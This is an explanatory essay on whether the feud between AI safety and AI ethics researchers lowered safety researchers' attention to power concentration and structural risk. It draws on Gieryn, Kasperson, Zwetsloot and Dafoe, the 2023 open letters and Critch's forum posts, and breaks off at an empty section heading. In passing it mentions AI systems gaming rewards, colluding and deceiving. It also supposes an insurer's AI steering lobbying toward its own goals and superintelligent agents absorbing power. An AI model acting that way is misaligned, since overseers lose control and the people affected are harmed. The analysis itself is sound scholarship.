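# How the rivalry between AI safety and AI ethics affected attention to power and structural risk

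## AI safety, AI ethics and the claim about structural risk

AI safety and AI ethics are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence does harm and how to prevent it. People in AI safety work mainly on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and preventing catastrophes, including human extinction. People in AI ethics work mainly on fairness, accountability and transparency, and on the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The two communities have quarrelled in public for years and rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that over 80% of collaborations were within one community.

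Some people blame this rivalry for a gap in AI safety research. They argue that safety researchers came to see power, distribution and present-day harm as topics for AI ethics, and so paid too little attention to a future in which AI works exactly as intended and still leaves a few people with unchecked power over everyone else. This is a hypothesis, and testing it requires some knowledge of the two communities and three ideas from outside the dispute: boundary-work, risk attenuation and structural risk.

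### The two communities

Both fields took their present form in the mid-2010s, as organisations began using machine learning in practice. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces their roots further back, to technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering. AI safety's founding concern came from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine more capable than people could escape human control and that extinction might follow. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned this concern into a technical agenda. The problems it listed included systems that cause damaging side effects, systems that game their reward, and the difficulty of supervising a machine on tasks too large for people to check.

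Much AI safety work takes place outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as an intellectual ecosystem of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they added preprints from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Discussion takes place on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that recruits through forums and careers advice and builds its knowledge through forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They link it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism,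 the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in choosing what to do now.

Funding came from the same circles. The Future Fund, which gave away part of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, made large grants to these causes in 2022 and dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving (*Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*), has funded the field for longer.

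AI ethics has a more conventional academic home. Its researchers draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and the field gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. Its two main conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), both date from 2018. Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, call FAccT the central venue for scholars in the area. The field's funders are harder to describe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, and note that sociological work like Ahmed and colleagues' study of AI safety is largely lacking for AI ethics. Anyone who blames AI safety's culture for its choice of topics therefore has no equally detailed account of AI ethics for comparison.

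Ethics and safety researchers typically study quite different questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some topics mostly in ethics papers, including whether people can appeal against automated decisions, how employers use software to manage workers, and who agreed to have their data collected. Topics that appear mostly in safety papers include whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, whether AI agents might collude, and what happens when systems improve themselves. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models and weak governance, but when something goes wrong, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers, as Roytburg and Miller put it, see a social and technical system that reproduces old inequities at scale.

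People often describe the rivalry between AI safety and AI ethics as a split between long-term and near-term concerns. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, places himself mostly on the safety side and wants to drop those labels because many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years. The word "safety" doesn't clearly separate the fields either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the simplest definition of AI safety, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. That definition would include work on biased hiring software.

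Policymakers are no more consistent about what safety means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counts discrimination and bias among the failures of an unsafe system. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, targeted mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could satisfy one document and fail the other.

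### Boundary-work

If the subject matter does not fix the border, people must be drawing it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this activity "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). He asked what scientists gain by saying that science is different from everything else, whereas philosophers had long tried to say what makes it different. Scientists do boundary-work when they credit science with selected qualities in order to mark some other activity as non-science. Gieryn found three uses for it.

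Scientists use boundary-work to expel rivals. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists tried to discredit the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull, by saying that phrenology had religious ambitions, that its theories were too vague to test, and that its followers appealed to popular opinion over expert judgement. The anatomists succeeded. The university denied the chair of logic to George Combe, the leading phrenologist, and the British Association never gave him the phrenological section he wanted.

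They also use it to expand into areas that others control. John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian London, wanted public money for science and a place for it in education, but both clergymen and engineers stood in his way. He described science as useful and based on observable fact when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth having for its own sake when he argued against the engineers, who had produced steam engines and telegraphs.

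They also use it to protect their autonomy by placing the blame for bad consequences elsewhere. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted tighter control over scientific publication because it feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American research. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that the damage came from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and hardly at all from basic research in universities. In the same report, the panel reminded legislators how much basic research had contributed to American technology.

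Gieryn expected to find boundary-work among disciplines and specialities within science too, so it is reasonable to look for it between two camps of AI researchers. A safety researcher who says that bias is "not really safety" is doing boundary-work, and so is an ethics researcher who says that extinction is science fiction. But nothing in Gieryn's three cases shows that people inside a boundary stop thinking about what lies outside it. The Edinburgh case suggests the opposite, since physiological psychologists later adopted some of the ideas of phrenology's founder even though Combe himself remained excluded. A field can therefore exclude its rivals and still study their topics. A field trying to expand would take over those topics, whereas the hypothesis about AI safety requires the field to neglect them.

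### Risk attenuation

Research on how societies respond to risk is a better guide to how drawing a line can lead to overlooking a danger. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar while some serious ones get little attention. They described scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and circles of colleagues as a chain of relay stations that receive signals about a danger, drop some, and pass the rest on louder or quieter. Their examples of attenuation, where the signal fades along the way, are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented dangers that drew little public interest at the time.

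One of their cases resembles the situation in AI safety because attention to the risk faded among the assessors themselves. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was studying ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. Americans were anxious about their food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. As a result, politicians, journalists and the public heard from the start about contaminated food and water but not about the air, without anyone having to suppress the information.

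Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, so any claim that a risk has been attenuated needs a standard to compare against. They mostly compare public concern with expert assessment. Here the safety researchers are the experts, so the fairest standard is their own. Attenuation then means that a group gives a risk less attention than its own evidence would justify. Some attenuation is normal, since nobody could cope with giving every danger full attention.

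A further difficulty for the hypothesis is that Kasperson and colleagues expect conflict between social groups to make a risk more prominent, as partisans speak out and recruit. The feud between AI safety and AI ethics could therefore have drawn more attention to the risks each side championed. The risks most likely to lose attention would be those that neither side had taken up.

### Accident, misuse and structure

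In 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse happens when people use a system unethically, often with malice, such as a fraudster with a cloned voice. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, to a faulty machine or a guilty person. They proposed also taking a structural perspective, which covers the ways a technology changes everyone's incentives and surroundings.

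Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway network before the First World War. On one reading of how the war began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed even defensive states towards fighting. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. To recognise a structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one person had behaved differently. If the danger would have stayed much the same, its cause is structural. They compare such a risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

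Structural conditions also affect how machines behave. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared a jerky ride would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

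A hypothetical case shows what each of the three categories covers. Suppose an insurance company brings in AI to handle sales, claims and customer service, and lays off 90% of its employees within three years. The system performs well, and the company breaks no laws. Prices fall, competitors who kept their staff lose customers, and the company ends up with most of the market. It has hardly any employees left who could strike. The government relies on it for a large share of tax revenue, and ministers respond quickly when it contacts them.

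An analyst looking for accidents would check whether the system did what its designers intended. This check would catch claims refused in error, as well as the more alarming case of an AI that had begun to steer the company's lobbying towards its own goals. If the system works as intended, the analyst has nothing to report.

An analyst looking for misuse would look for a culprit, and might find one. The directors could use the AI to send legislators thousands of fake letters from voters, to find material for blackmail, or as part of a plan to take over the state. Prosecution and limits on access are sensible remedies for these abuses, but they don't address lawful lobbying by a company that grew rich from cheap insurance.

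The structural perspective explains the rest. If the chief executive were replaced by one who wanted to keep the staff, a competitor would make the same cuts and take the market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list both economic mechanisms at work here: returns to scale that favour big companies, and AI that makes it increasingly attractive to replace labour with capital. The political effects follow from these, though they do not spell them out.

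This perspective can overlook responsibility. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that calling a problem structural suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A director who saw the political opening early and planned for it could avoid blame by citing "incentives". The perspective also leaves open which workers lost most and what anyone owes them, and a researcher in AI ethics would probably begin with those questions.

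The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, acknowledges that the categories overlap, which matters for questions of power. Power concentration, in which AI lets a small group gain unchecked power over everyone else, can be planned or can develop without anyone intending it, so only some of it is structural. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their contribution, is almost entirely structural.

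Zwetsloot and Dafoe were close to AI safety. Both had posts at the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and they thanked OpenAI for its support. By 2019 they had published the concept of structural risk, with monopoly and lost jobs among their examples, so ignorance of the idea cannot explain any later neglect of it.

### The claim in three links

Put together, the hypothesis runs as follows:

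1. The rivalry sorted topics between the camps, and power and distribution went to AI ethics.
2. The sorting lowered attention to power inside AI safety.
3. The lowered attention had costs.

Each link can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each of the three links a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 34% chance.

The best evidence for sorting would be statements from safety researchers, made at the time, that they were leaving a question alone because it belonged to ethics. An experiment could also test whether safety researchers rate the same proposal lower when it is written in the vocabulary of AI ethics. Evidence that ethics researchers claimed power as their own subject and warned safety researchers off would also count, since both camps could have contributed to the division. A difference in topics alone is much weaker evidence,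 because the fields drew on different disciplines from the start, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension comes from that inheritance. There is already some evidence against sorting. According to Bo and colleagues, AI safety responded to its critics by broadening into technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems. That looks more like the rivalry widening the agenda, although neither topic is quite the same as power.

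The claim that rivalry with AI ethics lowered safety researchers' attention to power implies both that they neglect the subject and that the rivalry is one reason. Evidence of neglect would be a gap between how serious they consider power concentration and how many people and how much money they devote to it. If the rivalry contributes, the gap should be larger among researchers who define themselves against AI ethics than among those who ignore the dispute. If both groups neglect power equally, the explanation probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in funders' preferences or the difficulty of studying power through clean experiments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allow that funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main drivers of open confrontation between the fields. If those forces also shaped researchers' choice of topics, rivalry and neglect would appear together without one causing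 the other.

Harm is the hardest link to establish, because the evidence has to include what would otherwise have happened. A convincing case would name a particular law, company charter or grant programme that turned out worse, and show that someone could have improved it with knowledge available at the time. The case is weaker if ethics researchers, economists and competition lawyers were doing the work anyway and decision-makers were listening to them, because then the division of labour worked. It is stronger where nobody was doing the work, and the insurance company is a plausible example. Researchers who document existing harms would find its political power too speculative, and those who worry about losing control would see little to fear in its obedient software. Even there, safety researchers would have had to take time from other work to study power, so any estimate of the harm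 has to subtract what that other work achieved.

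## How the two camps described each other in public

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, took a year's leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the feuding splinter groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström, who retells the story, thinks the joke exaggerates the hostility, but not by as much as he would like.

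Aaronson was a newcomer describing a feud, and his joke takes neither side. It is interesting mainly for its date, because a quarrel that a prominent computer scientist could miss until 2022 can't have been very well known outside the two fields. It became well known in spring 2023.

### The pause letter and the parrots

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two eminent AI researchers. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk.

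People remember the letter for its drafters' fear of losing control to machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but the drafters also wrote about power and distribution. They asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and wanted well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". For the claim that AI poses profound risks, they cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a famous 2021 AI ethics paper about the biases and environmental impact of large language models.

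This is what Gieryn calls boundary-work by expansion. The institute used the other camp's research to support its own case, without suggesting that power was someone else's subject. But the pause it proposed addressed only some of the concerns it listed. The pause would not have limited how rich or influential a company could become by selling GPT-4.

The borrowing was poorly received. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, had lost her job at Google over it in December 2020. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Google wanted its employees' names taken off the paper, and Gebru said she would consider resigning unless the company met certain conditions. She says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned.

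Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the pause letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after Google. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reprinted the dangers they wanted people to discuss instead: the exploitation of workers and theft of data for the profit of a few companies, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens social inequality. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever "a few privileged individuals" decided to build.

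In the passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, the four authors call the institute longtermist and associate it with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed. Their criticism is an attempt at expulsion, and part of it resembles the Edinburgh anatomists' complaint that phrenology had religious ambitions.

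They also claimed power as a subject for AI ethics, more plainly than anyone on the safety side did that spring, but they didn't tell safety researchers to avoid it. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wanted everyone to worry less about imaginary digital minds and more about companies that were "rapidly centralizing power". A safety researcher could have read that as a rude invitation to work on power too.

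Other people the institute had cited were also unhappy. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, agreed with parts of the letter but not with its use of her work. A paper she co-wrote and presented at AIES, an ethics conference, argued that present-day AI could worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war and climate change, so it is hard to say which camp she belongs to. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone implies only that they endorse the sentence in question.

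The institute answered more fully in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated the same day as the Parrots authors' reply. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it answered "Absolutely not" and named discrimination and bias, misinformation, "the concentration of economic power", damage to labour, weaponisation and environmental degradation. It thanked the scholars and regulators working on these problems and pointed to laws it had supported.

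The FAQ matters more than the letter for the hypothesis about structural risk. In it, a safety organisation grouped concentrated economic power with biased software, among the harms that AI systems "of any capacity" create, and separated it from the dangers of very capable systems that had prompted the call for a pause. Someone who accepted that grouping might well conclude that power was a present-day problem that plenty of people were already working on. The institute itself didn't draw that conclusion. It wrote that the two kinds of challenge were not mutually exclusive, and Jones (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of the same date, covered the annual report of the AI Now Institute, an organisation on the ethics side.

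### Hinton and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google at the start of May 2023 and began warning that AI might take over. He told Reuters that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Some former colleagues asked why he had not spoken up in 2020, when Gebru lost her job. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was upset by his silence, Fortune (2023) reported in a separate article. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had stayed silent because he had never dealt with Gebru and colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case.

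Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines that outsmart people and take over. When Rolling Stone later asked whether he stood by this, he said the arrival of a superior digital intelligence was a graver threat to humanity than "bias and discrimination", which he said were happening now and needed urgent attention.

Hinton was ranking two sets of concerns, which doesn't quite fit any of Gieryn's three uses of boundary-work, because he wasn't expelling anyone or taking over their territory. The ranking required him to say what AI ethics was about, and he summarised it as bias and discrimination. Only about a month before the CNN interview, Gebru and her co-authors had named the concentration of power as one of their main worries. Hinton compared machines ruling people with machines treating people unfairly, and left out the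 possibility of a few people using machines to rule everyone else.

Meredith Whittaker noticed the omission. She had organised protests at Google against a military drone contract and now ran the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she paraphrased Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me." She argued that his warnings distracted people from the handful of corporations that control AI and will decide what it does and whom it serves.

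The most famous safety text of the year appeared on 30 May. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The statement is another case of expansion, because it claims a place for AI among dangers that governments already take seriously. It doesn't mention ethics, bias, jobs or power, but the omission alone is weak evidence of what the signatories cared about, because anyone who wants hundreds of signatures leaves out whatever might put people off. The list of signatories is more informative. In March the pause letter had called on AI laboratories to stop and had objected to rule by tech leaders. In May the heads of three of those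 laboratories signed the statement, so any sentence about concentrated power would have been partly about them.

Whittaker mocked the statement as tech leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute, which she advised. Other critics thought that talk of extinction let companies appear to want regulation while they dodged questions about copyright and surveillance. If so, the statement would fit Gieryn's remaining type, in which people protect their autonomy by placing the danger elsewhere, here in the future. That can't be the full explanation, because Hinton had just given up his job at Google and many of the other signatories were also researchers.

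### TESCREAL

The harshest attempt at expulsion came in 2024, when Gebru and Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday. The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap, and most expect technology to transform humanity or its future. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the speaker explaining the idea calls transhumanism (the project of enhancing human beings) the backbone of the bundle and longtermism a "galaxy brain" on top.

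Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics and other discredited ideas. They group AI safety with accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. According to Häggström's summary of a podcast, Torres concluded that even safety researchers who now ask for a slowdown can't be trusted, because they would rejoin the race to superintelligence once they thought they could control it.

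Defenders of AI safety replied that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology". He also accuses them of cutting the last 14 words of Hinton's statement to Rolling Stone when they quoted it. The cut makes Hinton sound indifferent because it removes his concession that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention.

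In the TESCREAL argument, Gebru and Torres accuse safety researchers of being part of what is wrong with the distribution of power. A safety researcher who reads this could easily want nothing to do with the subject of power, or could take it up to prove them wrong.

*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, comes closer to the charge of neglect. It claims that longtermism "leaves harmful socioeconomic structures critically unexamined", but attributes this to longtermism's comfortable fit with the existing economic order. If that explanation is right, safety researchers would have neglected structural questions even without the rivalry with AI ethics.

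### Who was hostile to whom

While reading for his 2024 essay, Häggström came to see the feud as less symmetrical than he had expected. Calls for the other side to withdraw from public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. One example he gives is a June 2023 Nature editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On the safety side he found little apart from Hinton's comparison and the occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethicists' work, but they do complain about ethicists telling them to stop.

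Häggström is open about where he stands, and he signed the pause letter. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give a more even-handed list of both camps' grievances in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, which they wrote to help calm the dispute.

On their account, people in AI ethics complain that:

- safety researchers are a cloistered group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who overlook social harms because they are unlikely to suffer them;
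- they assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence;
- they have better organisation, recruit students more effectively, place sympathisers in influential positions and so draw money and attention away from current harms;
- they wave away ethicists' expertise, dismissing their concerns as "pet issues" or as a fight over status.

People in AI safety complain that:

- ethicists dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments;
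- they use insults such as "spicy autocorrect" for language models and "pseudo-religious" for the people who fear them;
- they attack researchers' motives through TESCREAL;
- they make researchers pay a social and professional price for raising serious concerns in good faith.

Safety researchers object mostly to what ethicists say about them. Ethicists also object to what is said about them, but they raise complaints about money, access and standing that the safety camp does not. Häggström's comparison covers only who tells whom to be quiet, and a camp that already has the public's attention has little reason to do that. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, describes the fear of existential risk as the loudest perspective in the debate.

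Some of the ethicists' grievances are hard to check, however, because Bristow and colleagues withheld a number of references to protect individuals, including their source for the "pet issues" remark. Google's managers were responsible for the most serious harm, the end of Gebru's career there. The only link to AI safety researchers is that Hinton stayed silent, and he had not yet publicly joined their cause. Häggström is probably right that the calls for silence came mostly from one side, but it is much less clear that the contempt did.

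Häggström's own essay contains a milder version of the tactic he dislikes. He thinks ethicists reject existential risk on weak grounds, and one of his explanations, which he labels as speculation, is that many of them see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups and can't make sense of a danger that kills everyone equally. Gebru and Torres also explain their opponents' beliefs by ideology, but Häggström is more polite about it, and he wants ethics and safety to be allies against the accelerationists.

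### Did anyone give power to ethics?

The hypothesis holds only if safety researchers regarded power and distribution as the ethicists' business. Most of their public descriptions of AI ethics don't mention power. In December 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage that Häggström quotes with approval, described the ethics side as people who want "less racist AI now". Häggström's own definition is broader, covering bias and social justice, deepfakes and the threat they pose to democracy, intellectual property, privacy and energy use. He describes AI safety as being about what happens when machines can rival humanity for control. Neither description covers which humans would be in control, and Hinton's didn't either.

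The clearest exception is an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*. Its author writes that people such as Gebru, Mitchell and Kate Crawford view the risks of AI "through the lens of structural power", meaning who owns the technology, who builds it and whose data goes into it. On this view, bias and lost privacy are symptoms. The post summarizes the Parrots authors' position much better than Hinton did, though it does treat power as the other camp's subject. But it did not advise effective altruists to leave that subject alone. Its author had noticed growing hostility from the other camp, asked how to work with it, and suggested that its members should be natural allies of effective altruism.

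Bristow and colleagues' description of each camp's stereotype is further evidence of sorting. The stereotypical ethics researcher worries about inequality, "power imbalances" and the mistreatment of workers, while the stereotypical safety researcher worries about extinction and sees the problem as technical. They describe these caricatures to challenge them, but they also think the caricatures influence public debate. A student choosing a field in 2024 could easily have come to think of power as an ethics topic, even if no safety researcher had said so.

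Meanwhile, prominent safety advocates were contradicting the stereotype. Bristow and colleagues list, among the safety camp's worries, Bengio's concern that powerful actors may use AI in ways that harm others. A year earlier, the pause letter's drafters had complained about unelected tech leaders.

In the public record, several safety researchers seem not to have noticed how much the ethicists cared about power, but none says the subject should be left to them. This suggests that the rivalry may have done its damage through caricature. Safety researchers who thought AI ethics was about racist chatbots had no reason to read its work on corporate control, and would have missed corporate control when they drew up their own lists of dangers. That would still be harm caused by the rivalry, but it would come from misunderstanding rather than from deference to another field's territory, and better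 summaries would partly fix it.

### Since 2024

The Future of Life Institute has moved towards the subjects its critics accused it of ignoring. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, calling for American laws against both present harms and emerging threats. Its September 2025 statement on superintelligence was mostly about control, but it would also give the public a say. The signatories, now more than 130,000, called for a ban on developing such systems until scientists broadly agreed that they could be built safely and the public strongly supported building them.

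Power became a prominent concern in the institute's public statements in March 2026. The institute's list of open letters includes a Pro-Human AI Declaration from that month, whose backers warn that companies are replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". That month the institute also announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from harmful AI companion apps, a present-day problem.

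Another of its recent projects tends in the opposite direction. In his study *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". On his account, a company or government that tried to rule through such a system would lose power to it. If Aguirre is right, people who fear tyrants and people who fear machines have the same reason to want work on superintelligence stopped. But his argument also shifts attention from who holds power back to whether anyone can control the machine, the question AI safety started with. It doesn't address a company that becomes dominant using obedient software well short of superintelligence.

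These examples come from one campaigning organisation, which has good reasons to look for allies whatever its researchers think, so they don't show that ethicists have forgiven the other camp. Bristow and colleagues mention people who reject the idea of bridging the divide, though they believe these people are a minority.

The quarrel no longer seems central to public accounts of AI's factions. *Doomsday to Utopia*, ITPro Today's April 2023 guide to the rival factions, was prompted by the fight over the pause letter and presented them as small, strange subcultures. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for new AI journalists that was in circulation by April 2026, opens with other puzzles, including how Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren, who agree on very little, ended up supporting the same AI bill, and why people accuse a company founded to build AI safely of hypocrisy. Justen discloses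 that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety, so the choice of puzzles may reflect the safety side's view.

### Quarrels and research agendas

The public fight came too late to explain how AI safety got its agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, did not include power in its list of problems. The two camps had earlier tensions, and Yudkowsky was making snide remarks about AI ethics by 2020, but the open letters, the CNN interview and TESCREAL all date from 2023 and 2024. At most, they could have helped keep power off the agenda later.

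The people quarrelling are also unrepresentative. Hinton spent his career on neural networks and came to AI safety at 75. The Future of Life Institute's staff write to persuade governments. Bristow and colleagues think both traditional and social media overstate the conflict, and researchers' published papers are a better guide to how common confrontation is, because it can be counted there.

Most importantly, open letters don't show how researchers choose their projects, which is the decision the hypothesis is about. A young safety researcher choosing between a project on deceptive models and one on how AI could entrench a monopoly might pick the first because the second sounds like something Gebru would write. She might just as easily admire Gebru and still pick the first, because her supervisor has a grant for it and she knows how to run the experiment. She would look the same in public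 either way, and may well have signed the same letters.

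## Critch's account of an aversion to questions of power

Andrew Critch has given the most direct insider's account of why safety researchers might avoid the subject of power. A mathematician, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, and later joined Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling*, Critch (2021) wrote on LessWrong that effective altruists and the "rationality" community around the forum had become "systematically biased" to ignore power.

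Critch was describing people he had worked with for years, and his earlier self. He was also campaigning for more research on a topic he worked on. Much of his evidence comes from memory, and he labels each part of the post as "personal experience", "speculation" or "publicly verifiable facts".

### What he wanted people to study

Critch sorts AI problems by how many people and how many AI systems they involve. A "single/single" problem involves one person and one system, such as whether an assistant asked to book a flight does what its user wants. In a "multi/multi" problem, many people and organisations with conflicting aims use many interacting AI systems. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch argued that most alignment research is about the single/single case, and that success there would not be enough to keep humanity safe. In the comments,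 he accepted Dafoe's term "structural risk" as a helpful name for most of what worried him.

Critch's own research includes an example of how sharing an AI can go wrong. Two people with different beliefs build one AI to act for both of them, and they want a design with no alternative that both would prefer. If they had the same beliefs, the AI could give each person's wishes a fixed weight. As Critch explained in an interview with Filan (2020), when their beliefs differ the AI has to favour whoever turns out to predict better. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what actually happened. Suppose they start with equal weights, and each day the first person expects rain with 80% probability and the second with 40%. Every rainy day doubles the first person's relative weight, so after three rainy days her wishes count eight times as much as the second person's.

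Both agreed to this because each expected to be right. The AI works as designed, and one partner gradually loses his say. Critch told Filan that he did not recommend building such systems and saw the theorem partly as a negative result. He wanted people with different beliefs to be able to share control of AI, because sharing is fairer and gives them less to fight over.

### "Whose values?"

As a graduate student, around 2010 to 2013, Critch often tried to persuade other students that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They would answer by asking who would set the standard of safety, or whose values a safe AI would promote. These questions are reasonable, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly could still be used to harm other people. But as Critch remembers it, the students almost never asked them to work out how people with different interests could prevent the catastrophe together,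 and the conversation moved away from extinction. He built up "a kind of resistance" to people who raised such questions.

By 2015 Critch had begun to think that conflicts between stakeholders would contribute to the risk of extinction, even at a technical level. Other people who worried about extinction often reacted to this idea as he used to, with what he calls an "immune response". He found it easier to discuss with morally conscious AI researchers outside the community than with people in and around LessWrong. More than one LessWrong reader told him privately that the outsiders cared about these questions because they reasoned badly, and that a community as careful in its reasoning as LessWrong would have noticed if the questions mattered.

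Those private remarks are the closest thing in the post to boundary-work against another group of researchers. They are also hard for outsiders to rebut, because taking an interest in power makes someone a less credible judge of whether it matters.

Critch's account is better evidence of his own aversion than of other people's. A colleague who listened carefully and disagreed with him might have looked much like one who was avoiding the subject. One commenter, who thought he might be among the people Critch had in mind, wrote that he was excited about work on cooperation and bargaining, that he and Critch disagreed about particular arguments, and that a general aversion to political thinking didn't easily explain the disagreement.

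Another comment is better evidence of this aversion. A reader who thought the argument was decent warned that the phrase "power dynamics" would "correctly" cause a bunch of people to dismiss the post without reading the details, and he suggested "bargaining dynamics" instead. If he was right, a writer on this forum could lose part of the audience through word choice alone. But this was a prediction, and nobody in the thread tested it.

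### Silence, politics and the single user

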